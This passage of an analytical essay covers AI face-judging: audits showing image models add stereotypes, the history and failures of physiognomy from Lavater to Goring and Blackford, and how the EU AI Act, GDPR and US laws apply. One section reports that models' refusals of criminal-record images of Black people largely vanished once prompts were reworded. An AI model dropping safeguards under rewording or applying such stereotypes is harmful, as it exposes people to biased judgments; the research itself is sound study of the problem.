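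The stereotypes then carried over into text. Datta and colleagues gave the edited images to chatbots that would not identify who was gay. The researchers asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel, without mentioning sexual orientation or how they had made the images. Sketches of "gay" images more often included jobs in fashion and theatre, while those of "straight" images more often included contact sports such as soccer.

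Requests about crime gave a similar result, but only after a flawed first attempt. Datta and colleagues first asked the models to make people look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. A classifier separated the two sets of images from OpenAI's model with 97% accuracy because the model had added police placards and mugshot backgrounds. A classifier could succeed by detecting a placard, much as Hashemi and Hall's network could have succeeded by detecting a scanned print.

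When the researchers told the models not to add such things, accuracy fell to 86% for OpenAI's images and 77% for Google's, with wide margins of error. Qwen, a freely available Chinese model, produced "criminal" and "innocent" faces that a classifier could barely tell apart, so not every model has a clear visual stereotype of a criminal, or at least not one it applies on request.

Refusals also fell when the wording changed. Under the first version, OpenAI's model refused 79.3% of requests for a Black person with a criminal record and 17.3% of requests for a Black person without one. Under the revised version, which ruled out mugshots but still asked for a criminal record, both companies' models complied with more than 97% of requests.

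## What happened when earlier forms of physiognomy were tested and put to use?

Babylonian diviners kept lists of "physiognomic omens", facial features that supposedly foretold the course of a person's life. Greek writers, including Aristotle, instead used the body to judge character. Andrews and colleagues quote the physician Galen, who noted that physiognomists call a man with a hairy chest hot-tempered and one with hairy thighs lecherous. Galen accepted that they had learned this "from experience", but complained that they never looked for the cause. The same complaint applies to a classifier with a high AUC when nobody knows whether jaws or camera angles produced the result.

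### Physiognomy in the vagrancy laws

English law treated face reading as a way of tricking people out of money. A statute of 1530–31 against beggars and vagabonds covered people who pretended to know physiognomy or palmistry. Parliament repeated the wording in 1597 and the 1740s, listing physiognomy alongside fortune-telling, and some American states later copied the wording.

These laws were meant to control people who wandered the country without a settled living. Parliament did not investigate whether faces reveal character, and the laws did not threaten a gentleman who read his guests' faces at dinner. When Parliament rewrote the law in 1824, it still banned deceptive fortune-telling "by palmistry or otherwise" but no longer named physiognomy.

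### Lavater's portraits and Lichtenberg's objections

By then physiognomy had become respectable, largely because of Johann Kaspar Lavater, a Zurich pastor who published four illustrated volumes on it in the 1770s. He claimed that beauty and virtue go together: "In proportion as he is morally good, he is handsome." His evidence was his own intuition about portraits. He already knew the reputations of many of the people they showed, so he could easily see the traits he expected, such as genius in a great poet's forehead.

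People used physiognomy in ordinary decisions. Charles Darwin recalled that the captain of the *Beagle*, an admirer of Lavater, nearly turned him down for the voyage because of the shape of his nose. The dissertation *A Beautiful Mind* describes physiognomy in early America as a popular science and an everyday way of detecting character, in a society that professed equality but remained very unequal.

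Lichtenberg, a physicist at Göttingen, thought that passing expressions show what a person is feeling, but he distinguished reading them from physiognomy. He also accepted that an expression repeated for years can leave a mark on the face. But he pointed out that some people's skin wrinkles after fewer repetitions than others', so a wrinkle is a poor guide to the habit behind it. The same objection applies to one of the links that Kosinski and colleagues propose between politics and faces, the wrinkles left by years of smiling.

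He also compared people with the weather. Astronomers could predict an eclipse years ahead, but whole academies of observers could not say whether the sun would shine in two days. He expected character to be even harder to infer, because a human life depends on far more causes than the weather does. This is a good argument against confident judgments of individuals, but it doesn't rule out a weak average correlation.

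Lichtenberg also warned that if physiognomy ever became what Lavater hoped, people would hang children before they had committed the crimes that deserved the gallows.

### Galton's averaged convicts

A century after Lavater, Sir Edmund Du Cane, the head of England's prisons, wanted to know whether different kinds of criminals had different kinds of faces. He gave photos of convicts to Francis Galton, the statistician who later founded eugenics. Du Cane reasoned that if criminals shared certain features, they must have been "born or bred" to crime, and the authorities would have to treat them as incurable or take charge of them very early in life.

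Galton's method, which Galton's *Composite Portraits* set out in 1878, was to average the photos on a single photographic plate. He pricked two pinholes in each portrait so that he could hang the whole set on the same pair of pins, with all the eyes in the same place. If one portrait needed an exposure of 80 seconds, he gave each of eight portraits ten seconds. The darkness at any point of the finished picture is then roughly the average for the eight faces:

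c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈) / 8

A scar on one face appears at an eighth of its normal strength, while a heavy brow that all eight men share appears at full strength. Outlines become bands, which are wider where the faces varied more. Du Cane expected any criminal feature to stand out as a clear line among the blur.

Galton averaged the faces of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery, and no shared villainous feature appeared. The averaged faces were much better looking than the originals and had lost their "special villainous irregularities". In *Description of the Composites* (1883), he called the pictures "interesting negatively rather than positively" and explained that each convict looked villainous in a different way.

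Neither man had hoped for this result, and it was reported honestly, but it is weaker evidence against a criminal type than it seems. Averaging makes almost anyone better looking because it removes blemishes and asymmetries. Galton knew this, and printed a letter from a New Zealander, A. L. Austin, who had merged pairs of ladies' portraits in a stereoscope and found the combined face more beautiful every time. The convicts' faces would therefore have looked better when averaged whether or not criminals differ from other people.

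The 1878 paper also lacks an averaged face of law-abiding men for comparison. Suppose 60% of violent criminals had heavy brows, compared with 50% of other men from the same streets. The brow would appear in the criminals' average at 60% of its full strength, but nobody could tell from that picture alone that heavy brows were more common among the criminals. Galton saw "the common humanity of a low type" in the averaged convicts without checking whether poor men who had never been in prison would have looked different.

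Galton also chose which faces to combine. In *Composite portraits and stereoscopic maps*, Galton (1909) recalled that for his first trial he picked three convicts who were "not greatly unlike". He failed to make good averages of asylum patients because their features were too irregular to blend. Because his method worked best on similar faces, it would tend to produce convincing types.

Galton's most useful check used portraits of 56 female hospital patients. He sorted them into 20 with thinner features and 36 with thicker ones, then averaged each group. The two averages still looked much alike because most of the women had features near the middle of the range. He added that two random groups would also have given closely similar results. Yet in his 1909 memoir he remembered the pictures as showing "two contrasted types", which suggests that viewers can easily read a difference into averaged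 faces.

### Why modern averages look different

The averaged faces that Wang and Kosinski printed differ visibly, partly because they averaged only faces with extreme scores, which exaggerates whatever cues the classifier used.

Large samples can also make two averaged faces look clearly different even when the groups almost completely overlap. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of faces, so with 2,500 faces in each group, it is a fiftieth of the variation between individuals. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the groups would then stand out in the averages. But given one face from each group, using that difference to tell which was which would give the right answer only about 53 times in 100.

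Averaging also keeps any cue that a group shares, whether or not it is part of the face. The sitters' waistcoat buttons were still visible in one of Galton's pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues noticed differences in eyebrows, eyeshadow and glasses in Wang and Kosinski's averages. A high camera makes eyebrows look more V-shaped and a low one flattens them, so the difference in eyebrows could come from how people held their phones.

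Galton's photos were less affected by differences in self-presentation because the prisons had taken them at about the same size and in much the same pose. But when he read his paper to the Anthropological Institute, a member named Hyde Clarke objected that an average is an artificial figure and not a natural type. Better photos can't fix this problem, since no convict had the averaged face in Galton's picture.

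### Lombroso's born criminal

Cesare Lombroso, an Italian doctor, made a stronger claim at the same time. In *Criminal Man*, first published in 1876, he argued that many criminals are throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, and that an expert can recognise them by physical signs, or stigmata, such as enormous jaws and jutting ears. He had begun by looking for differences between criminals, the insane and normal people. He admitted that his method was useless for telling criminals from the insane, but concluded that lawyers should study the criminal instead of crime in the abstract.

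According to *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957), Lombroso examined people by eye, without measuring instruments, and counted any marked departure from the average as an abnormality. This makes abnormalities very easy to find. If 5% of ordinary people depart markedly from the average on any one trait, and an examiner checks 37 unrelated traits, only about 15% (0.95³⁷) of ordinary people would have no abnormality. An examiner who knows he is looking at a convict will also tend to look harder.

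Stephen Jay Gould recounts in *The Mismeasure of Man* that Lombroso once applied his theory in a court case, advising on which of two stepsons had killed a woman. Lombroso declared one of them a perfect example of the born criminal, citing his jaws, cheekbones and thin upper lip, and the court convicted the man.

The idea that some people are born criminals also suggested a different purpose for prisons. It implied that the length of a sentence should depend on the type of person, not the offence. Griffiths, an English prison official who supported Lombroso's general conclusions, told a congress in Geneva that the authorities should either never have imprisoned certain convicts or never have released them.

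*Charles Goring's The English Convict* (Lombroso-Ferrero, 1914), written by Lombroso's daughter from his supporters' side, describes a test he proposed at a congress in Paris in 1889. A committee of supporters and opponents would examine 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people, and Lombroso promised to retract his theory if the groups proved identical. The committee never did the work, on the grounds that nobody could sort people into the three groups accurately. This was a serious problem, though Lombroso-Ferrero calls it a pretext. If the committee had picked the born criminals by their stigmata, it would have been certain to find stigmata among them.

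### Goring measures the convicts

Griffiths began a larger test in English prisons in 1901, and Charles Goring, a prison doctor who opposed Lombroso, soon took it over. Goring and his colleagues recorded 96 traits for each of more than 3,000 convicts, and the statistician Karl Pearson's laboratory helped analyse the data. The government published the results in 1913 as *The English Convict*.

Goring first showed how far impressions of criminals could mislead. He made one composite from 30 drawings of criminals as artists imagined them and another from 30 photographs of real criminals, and the two looked very different.

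Goring had little data on people outside prison, so he mostly compared different kinds of convicts. If stigmata reflected a criminal nature, he reasoned, they should differ between thieves and arsonists, for example, and be more common in men who kept returning to prison. Driver reports that only six of the 37 physical traits had a correlation above 0.15 with the type of crime. The average correlation was 0.107, compared with the 0.075 that Goring expected from chance alone. A man's number of convictions and time in prison were unrelated to his head size, his head shape or the distance between his eyes, which was one of the three measurements that Wu and Zhang picked out a century later.

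For a few traits, such as head shape, hair colour and the shape of the nose, Goring could also compare convicts with people outside prison. His comparison groups included Oxford, Cambridge and Scottish students, schoolboys, London professors, German recruits, patients in Scottish asylums and soldiers of the Royal Engineers. The main difference was that convicts' heads were slightly smaller in circumference than the Engineers'. *Head of the Convict*, a 1913 newspaper report, described convicts' heads as almost identical to students'.

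These were poor comparison groups, because few convicts came from the same classes as Oxford students, and other researchers had measured the non-criminals with different techniques. Wu and Zhang's photos had a similar problem. But differences in class and technique would normally make two groups look less alike, so Goring's failure to find much difference is more convincing than Wu and Zhang's success in finding one.

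A better objection, made by critics such as the Harvard anthropologist Earnest Hooton, is that Goring's adjustments for age, height and intelligence could make real differences vanish. If criminals were born small, for example, adjusting for height would remove part of what Lombroso had predicted. But Lombroso claimed that criminals were a distinct type with distinctive features, and small men with correspondingly small heads would not be one.

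### What Goring still thought was inherited

Goring did find that most convicts, except fraudsters, were shorter and lighter than other people, even within the same social class. He doubted that being small caused crime, since English criminals differed in height from those in Scotland and New South Wales. He suggested instead that part of the difference arose because weaker men were less likely to escape arrest, and that their sons inherited both their height and their chance of conviction.

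However, he believed that a tendency to crime was itself largely inborn. He called it the "criminal diathesis", a predisposition present to some degree in everyone and strong enough in some people to bring them to prison. These are the main correlations he relied on, with the result for physical traits for comparison:

| Goring's correlation between | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of crime and physical traits (average of 37) | 0.107 |
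| Criminality and low intelligence | 0.66 |
| Criminality of parents and their children | 0.60 |
| Criminality of brothers | 0.45 |
| Criminality of husbands and wives | 0.64 |

The figure for intelligence has the same weakness as Lombroso's stigmata. Goring had criticised Lombroso for trusting his senses, but the investigators in his study also relied on impression when they rated each convict as intelligent, slightly intelligent, weak-minded or an imbecile. They did this although the Binet intelligence scale was available. They also knew that everyone they rated was a convict.

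He estimated that 33% of convicts' sons became criminals, compared with 4.5% of other men's sons, according to Lombroso-Ferrero. But criminal fathers can pass on poverty, a neighbourhood and police attention as well as biological traits. Goring tried to measure the influence of bad example separately. He argued that a son must learn burglary or fraud from someone, but needs no teacher for arson or sexual offences. The parent-child correlations were 0.48 to 0.58 for the first group of crimes and 0.45 to 0.50 for the second, so he put the influence of example at only 0.05 to 0.1.

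The subtraction removes most of the environmental influence it was supposed to measure. If a poor home or a hostile police force raised the correlation by 0.3 for every crime, the difference between the two groups of crimes would stay the same, and Goring would have attributed the whole 0.3 to heredity.

Another of Goring's arguments fails for a simpler reason. Half of the criminal wives had criminal husbands, but only one in eight criminal husbands had a criminal wife. Goring argued that if crime spread between spouses, wives would have to be four times as infectious as husbands. But both fractions count the same couples. If both spouses were criminals in 100 couples, there would be 200 criminal wives and 800 criminal husbands in total. The fractions differ by a factor of four only because there were four times as many criminal husbands as criminal wives, so the difference is not evidence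 about whether crime spreads within a marriage.

Goring largely disproved the claim that criminals have distinctive faces, but then recommended a policy that could harm far more people than face reading had. He wanted better education and supervision, but he thought the real cure for crime was to regulate the reproduction of people with feeble-mindedness, epilepsy, insanity or "defective social instinct".

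Lombroso's supporters welcomed this. Lombroso-Ferrero declared Goring "more Lombrosian than Lombroso". She was delighted by his remark that one should pick the smallest, least intelligent and most antisocial of 13 free men to find one who resembled the criminal population. She argued that if it took 13 people to find one such man, criminals must be abnormal. She was right that Goring and Lombroso both blamed crime on the criminal's constitution. But Goring's example combines height with intelligence and conduct, so it doesn't support the idea that an expert can recognise a criminal by his jaw.

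Driver reports that most American criminologists later remembered *The English Convict* as the book that finally discredited Lombroso, and overlooked Goring's own biological theory. The idea of a criminal body also persisted. In the 1940s, according to Andrews and colleagues, the American William Herbert Sheldon claimed he could scientifically predict criminality and leadership from the shape of the whole body.

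### Hiring blondes and brunettes

While criminologists argued about Goring, American businesses were using physiognomy to hire workers. Katherine Blackford, a doctor, taught employers to choose workers by their colouring, profile, skin texture and other visible signs. In her system, blondes were dynamic, aggressive and changeable, and so suited to selling, while brunettes were patient, serious and thoughtful. A convex profile supposedly meant quickness and energy, and a concave one meant slow deliberation.

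*The Rise and Fall of Katherine Blackford's Character Analysis* (Zickar, 2024) reports that her system was popular in business from about 1914 to 1925. Blackford and Newcomb promised a "new science of judging men" in *Analyzing Character* (1916), and the title page of a 1917 printing reads "Thirty-third Thousand".

The scientific support for physiognomy consisted largely of analogies. *Employment psychology*, a textbook of the period, discusses the claim that fine skin is a sign of a fine mind because the brain begins as an ingrowth of the embryo's skin. The textbook accepts the embryology but rejects the inference, because a shared origin doesn't show that skin and mind remain related.

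The system was also hard to prove wrong. Followers learned that each sign was certain as far as it went, but that a second or third set of signs could modify the first. If a blonde salesman turned out to be timid, the analyst could attribute this to his chin. An employer would also rarely learn that someone he had turned away was a good worker, because he never saw that person work.

Paterson and Ludgate tested Blackford's claim about colouring in 1922. They asked people to rate blondes and brunettes they knew on the traits Blackford assigned to each group. The raters found each group's supposed traits about as often in the other group. The lack of a difference is more persuasive because the raters could see everyone's hair, so any belief in the stereotype would have pushed their ratings apart.

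In 1924, Cleeton and Knight tested more of the system by measuring students' heads and faces and comparing the measurements with ratings of character by close acquaintances. The correlations were close to zero. Strangers who judged the students by appearance largely agreed with one another, but their judgments had little to do with the acquaintances' ratings. Psychologists have found the same agreement and poor accuracy in first impressions ever since.

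Ratings by friends are an imperfect measure of character, and both studies were small by modern standards, but other tests had similar results. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1920s handbook, warned that attempts to connect such signs with character or ability had "uniformly failed" to find useful correlations. The introduction to Hollingworth's *Vocational Psychology* had already dismissed physiognomy and phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, as "vain hopes".

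Zickar credits these psychologists with discrediting Blackford's system, and counts their work among the first efforts to show that science mattered in the workplace. Her success also taught them that they had to sell their own methods to employers, because good evidence was not enough. A company that buys personality scores from photos today faces much the same choice as Blackford's customers did, although a neural network is much harder to inspect than her rules about blondes.

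### Race and the Nazi state

Racial physiognomy applied the same kind of reasoning to whole peoples. Its proponents ranked groups by their features, assigned a character to each, and presented the ranking as a fact of nature. According to Andrews and colleagues, such theories helped justify slavery and colonial conquest throughout the nineteenth century. They mention the English writer Robert Southey, who looked over slaves for sale in Lisbon "with a physiognomic eye" to see whether they differed from other people.

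*Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022) calls physiognomy racist as well as baseless, and cites the historian Richard Gray's *About Face*, which follows German physiognomic thought from Lavater to Auschwitz. Later figures in that history include the race theorists Hans F. K. Günther and Ludwig Ferdinand Clauss. Günther's 1922 handbook divided Germans into types such as the Nordic and the Alpine, illustrated them with photographs, and gave each a character. Clauss claimed to read a race's soul from its members' bearing and expressions, including the passing expressions that Lichtenberg had excluded from physiognomy.

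The photographs could not test any of this, because portraits chosen to fit an author's idea of a Nordic face cannot show that the idea is correct, and neither man had an independent measure of character. By 1933, Goring and the American psychologists had published their results, but the theories gained official support without having to pass such tests. A Nazi minister in Thuringia helped Günther get a professorship in 1930, and after 1933 the regime put racial science into German schools.

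Nazi laws relied less on faces than Nazi textbooks did. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 and their first decree classified people as Jewish mainly by how many of their grandparents had belonged to the Jewish religious community, which officials could look up in records. Andrews and colleagues connect physiognomic reasoning with the Nazis' forced sterilisation of more than 400,000 people, under a law that followed a model by the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin. But the sterilisation courts used medical diagnoses such as feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia and epilepsy. These are close to the conditions on Goring's list, so a state could accept his evidence against a criminal facial type and still pass such a law.

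Faces mattered most when papers were missing or when someone claimed that a Jewish father or grandfather was not a blood relative. The authorities could then order an anthropological examination. Experts compared the person's nose, ears, eyes and hair with those of the supposed relatives, or with photographs if the relatives were dead. Their opinion could decide whether the person was deported.

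## Which present rules cover these systems, and do they reach hidden cues?

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with face-judging models than most other laws. Article 5 bans a few uses of AI, and other articles set duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the bans, but it is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

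The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then.

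The amendment also added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, but neither concerns judging faces. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, they cover AI that generates material showing child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent.

The EU AI Act bars employers from using software to read applicants' emotions. It allows them to use software to score applicants' personality, and the act's high-risk duties for that use don't begin for another year.

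### Predicting crime

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that predicts the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Using software to label a stranger a likely criminal from a photo is therefore profiling.

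This ban doesn't mention biometric data, so its coverage doesn't depend on whether the software responds to a man's jaw, his faint smile or the texture of a scanned mugshot.

Police could try to get around the word "solely" in the ban by adding other information to the face score. According to the guidelines, any addition must be real, substantial and meaningful. The person's address or type of car would not help, because the act's preamble lists these as personal characteristics too. But the ban does not apply when software supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A force with solid evidence against a suspect could in principle add a face score, and the software would then be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

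The ban is also limited to crimes that people may commit or are about to commit. Wu and Zhang's classifier sorted men by whether they already had a record, so a seller could describe a similar product as a detector of past convictions. That defence would be weak if the police used the output to decide whom to watch.

The act does not cover military, defence or national security uses. This could matter for a product like Faception, which its makers market to defence contractors.

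### Reading emotions at work

Another ban covers AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines extend it to job applicants. They also limit it to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, posture and voice but not written text.

A system that detects a smile is doing emotion recognition only if it also infers an emotion, such as happiness. A company can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". The act's definition also includes intentions, so the ban could cover a score meant to show from an applicant's face whether she intends to stay in the job.

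Personality is neither an emotion nor an intention, which leaves a large gap in the ban. Suppose one program rates how cheerful an applicant looks and uses that rating to score her agreeableness. The ban applies because the program infers an emotion. A second program scores agreeableness directly from the video. Its developer can argue that it never infers an emotion, even if it responds to the same smile and makes the same mistakes.

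The act's preamble justifies the ban partly by "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability. The same concerns apply to personality scores, which agreed only modestly with questionnaires in the Russian study. Yet the act allows employers to infer personality from faces while banning them from inferring emotions. Lichtenberg would have found the banned inference more credible, since he trusted expressions as a guide to feelings but distrusted faces as a guide to character.

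### A politics classifier

The third ban covers biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. It applies only to systems used to infer someone's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

A classifier like Kosinski's falls within this list, but his research would not break the ban, because the act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The exemption ends when someone sells the system, puts it to use or tests it on people in real-world conditions. Releasing it under an open-source licence doesn't avoid the ban. Selling EU customers a classifier that guesses political party from a headshot therefore appears to be illegal.

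The guidelines describe a very similar case, in which a system analyses photos that people have uploaded to social media, infers their politics and sends them targeted political messages. The Commission considers this a banned practice, as it does a system that guesses users' sexual orientation to show them adverts.

The ban covers only the categorisation of individuals. A campaign would find it hard to avoid the ban by claiming that it wanted only the share of conservatives in a crowd, because a classifier like Kosinski's has to score each face before anyone can add up the results.

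A seller could also avoid naming the trait. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* raises the problem of systems designed to avoid an explicit inference while still producing a similar outcome. For example, a program might sort faces into an "audience A" that is mostly liberal and an "audience B" that is mostly conservative. The guidelines refer to systems whose objective is the inference, so a regulator would have to show what the categories were for.

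### Is a shirt collar biometric data?

The ban on biometric categorisation applies only if the system uses biometric data. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, "such as facial images". According to the guidelines, categorising people by their clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, doesn't count as biometric categorisation.

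The table applies these statements to the cues that audits have found. The guidelines directly address only some of these cues, and the entries for the rest are inferences from the definition.

| Cue | Biometric? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw shape, skin colour | Yes | Physical characteristics |
| Tattoo | Yes | The guidelines give inferring religion from tattoos as an example of a banned use |
| Smile, angle of the head | Probably | Expressions and gestures are behavioural characteristics |
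| Beard, make-up | Unclear | They are on the body, but people choose them |
| Collar, glasses, headscarf | No | Clothes and accessories |
| Bookshelf, lighting, blur | Probably not | They describe the room or the photo, not the person |

Oddly, this ban prohibits a program that infers religion from a cross tattooed on someone's neck, but not one that infers it from a cross on a chain.

The bigger problem is that a neural network doesn't separate these cues. Rasmussen and colleagues' politics classifier seems to have used both the collar and the face, and the guidelines don't address that combination.

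One way to resolve this is to look at the system's input. A program that finds a face, crops it and turns it into a list of numbers has processed a facial image, whichever part of the picture determines the score. The guidelines partly support this reading, because two of their examples are systems claimed to be capable of inferring race or religion. On this reading, a seller who advertises a face reader would be responsible for selling one, even if it didn't work as advertised.

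The alternative is to look at the cue that drives the score. A company accused of selling a politics classifier could then use a heat map to show that its product relied on collars, and argue that it only categorised people by their clothes. This would make a product that reads faces poorly easier to defend than one that reads them well.

The first reading is more convincing. The exclusion for clothes makes most sense for systems that ignore the face. *Biometrics*, the European Commission's page of examples for companies, describes one that police use to follow a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline, without extracting biometric features. A system that takes in a face and happens to rely on a collar is different, but a court could decide otherwise.

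### Must the data be able to identify someone?

Lawyers also have to decide whether data must identify a person to count as biometric. The EU's general data-protection law, the GDPR, counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, and both the European Commission and the Future of Privacy Forum consider it broader. But under Recital 14 in the act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition, which suggests a narrower reading.

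Some face-judging models produce face descriptors that can identify people, so those descriptors are biometric data on either reading. Kosinski's politics classifier and the Russian personality model, for example, both start from networks that can match two photos of the same person.

The choice of reading matters more for blurred or partly covered photos. Nobody could identify a person from the 25 patches of colour in Leuner's blurred photos, so on the narrow reading they aren't biometric data. On the broad reading they might be, since some of the colours come from skin and hair. The thin borders that Dawei Wang left uncovered show very little of the person and would be hard to call biometric on any reading. Yet classifiers trained on either kind of picture guessed sexual orientation, which is on the act's list, better than chance.

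### A personality score for job applicants

The act's list of banned inferences omits personality, although the European Commission's *Recital 16* includes "behavioural or personality traits" among the categories to which a biometric system might assign people. Software that scores conscientiousness from a face is therefore a form of biometric categorisation that the act permits.

It also falls outside the high-risk entry for biometrics, which covers inferences about sensitive or protected characteristics. Hogan Lovells explains that the entry doesn't cover guessing a customer's age or gender because the GDPR doesn't list those among its special categories of data. The GDPR doesn't list personality among them either.

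The act does cover the score when it is used in hiring. It classes AI for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, whatever data the AI uses, so the rule applies whether the score relies on a bookshelf in the background or the shape of a jaw. None of the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page involves scoring personality from a face or video. The closest are a tool that ranks candidates partly by their "social and emotional competencies" and one that scores their spoken answers, and both count as high-risk. Some hiring tools that play only a minor role are exempt from the high-risk label, but tools that profile people are not, and scoring personality is a form of profiling.

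Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists the main duties, which include risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. Article 10 contains a data-governance duty that is especially relevant to hidden cues. It requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and to check those data for biases. A developer whose labels came from website votes would have to say whether the labels were meant to measure personality or other people's impressions of it.

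But the act doesn't require an auditor to edit photos or match them on particular cues. A developer could report an average correlation of 0.24 with a questionnaire, describe the training data accurately, and never learn that the software responds to headscarves. How much the duties reveal will depend on the technical standards and on how closely regulators check. The amendment could help, because it extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

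Two other rules may apply before December 2027. The first is Article 50, which since August 2026 has required organisations that use biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it. An employer who scores applicants' faces should therefore be telling them. But the duty depends on biometric data, so the employer could again argue that a collar isn't biometric data.

The act also bans "social scoring", and this ban does mention personality characteristics. It covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time and lead to bad treatment that is unjustified or happens in an unrelated setting. According to the guidelines, a one-off rating from a single context generally isn't enough, so the ban probably doesn't cover scoring one interview video. A system that collected years of an applicant's holiday photos and scored her from them would come much closer to being covered.

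### A chatbot asked which of two faces to hire

Suppose a manager shows a general-purpose chatbot photos of two applicants and asks which one to hire. Lehr and colleagues' experiments suggest that chatbots tend to pick the face that looks more competent to people. None of the Article 5 bans clearly covers this, because competence is neither an emotion nor a listed trait.

A small change to the manager's question could make it illegal. The emotion ban applies if the manager asks which applicant seems happier. Asking which is more likely to be gay probably falls under the ban on biometric categorisation, although the company could object that a chatbot isn't built for that purpose.

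The chatbot's developer has responsibilities too, but the Commission accepts in its guidelines that the developer may not know how customers use the product. For bans tied to a specific purpose, the developer may have to rely mainly on forbidding the use in its terms and giving proper instructions. If it learns that a customer is breaking the ban, the Commission expects it to act.

Whether a chatbot counts as a high-risk hiring tool depends on its intended purpose, which includes what its developer says in advertising and instructions. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its developer has clearly and consistently excluded them. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are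 High Risk* (2026) adds that broad disclaimers are not enough. A company that advertises its chatbot to recruitment departments therefore could not avoid the high-risk classification with one sentence in its terms of service.

If the developer really has excluded hiring, responsibility can pass to the employer, because Article 25 transfers the developer's duties to anyone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. Few managers who paste two photos into a chat window will know this, and an outsider would struggle to find out that they had used the system this way.

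The act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, such as asking a chatbot which of two dating matches looks more trustworthy. The ban on categorisation also doesn't seem to cover the requests that Datta and colleagues studied, in which a model edits a portrait to make someone "look gay", because the model applies a stereotype without inferring anything about the person.

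### Data-protection law

The GDPR reaches hidden cues in a different way. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, background included. The GDPR also gives special protection to data that reveal someone's politics, religion or sexual orientation, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that inferences about such characteristics can qualify. So a guess about a man's politics can be protected whether the model based it on his jaw or his collar. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct, which matters for models that are wrong about a third of the time.

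Under the GDPR, a person can give explicit consent to the use of specially protected data, but the AI Act's ban on categorisation has no exception for consent. In the Commission's view, the ban narrows what the GDPR would otherwise allow. The Future of Privacy Forum replies that the act is supposed to leave the GDPR unaffected, and asks for further guidance.

Personality scores get less protection, but the GDPR still requires personal data to be accurate, relevant and fairly used. It also restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells personality scores could be responsible for an automated decision when employers reject everyone below a certain score.

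### Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, among the strictest American rules, requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's "face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. Photographs don't count as biometric identifiers, but courts have allowed claims over face scans made from them.

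This law requires consent before software scans a face. Interview software that maps an applicant's face therefore needs her consent, even if her glasses determine the score. A program that judged only the background would not need consent.

As in Europe, there is a dispute over whether the law covers face data that cannot identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law does not, which resembles the narrow reading of the AI Act. A company could then avoid the law by blurring every face before its model scored it, even if the model was no less accurate than one given clear images.

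Since 2020, Illinois has also required employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants in advance, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain consent. This comes close to requiring a list of cues, but employers can only list the cues they know about. A Retorio customer, for example, would have been unlikely to list bookshelves before the Bavarian reporters tested their effect.

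An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions.

### Discrimination and deception

Discrimination law can apply even when no one knows which cue a system relies on, because a claim can be based on the system's results. An American employer can be liable under federal law for a hiring test that screens out far more people of one race, sex or religion, unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. If software gives lower scores to applicants who wear headscarves, a Muslim woman could challenge it without proving anything about biometric data.

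In practice, a rejected applicant would need evidence that the software treats people like her differently, which applicants rarely have. Federal agencies have also become less likely to look for that evidence. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects, although private lawsuits remained possible.

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. These audits compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by religion. They could show that a tool favours men, but not that it does so by responding to make-up. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are more relevant because they identify tools that analyse facial expressions or tone of voice as potentially discriminatory, for example against people with disabilities.

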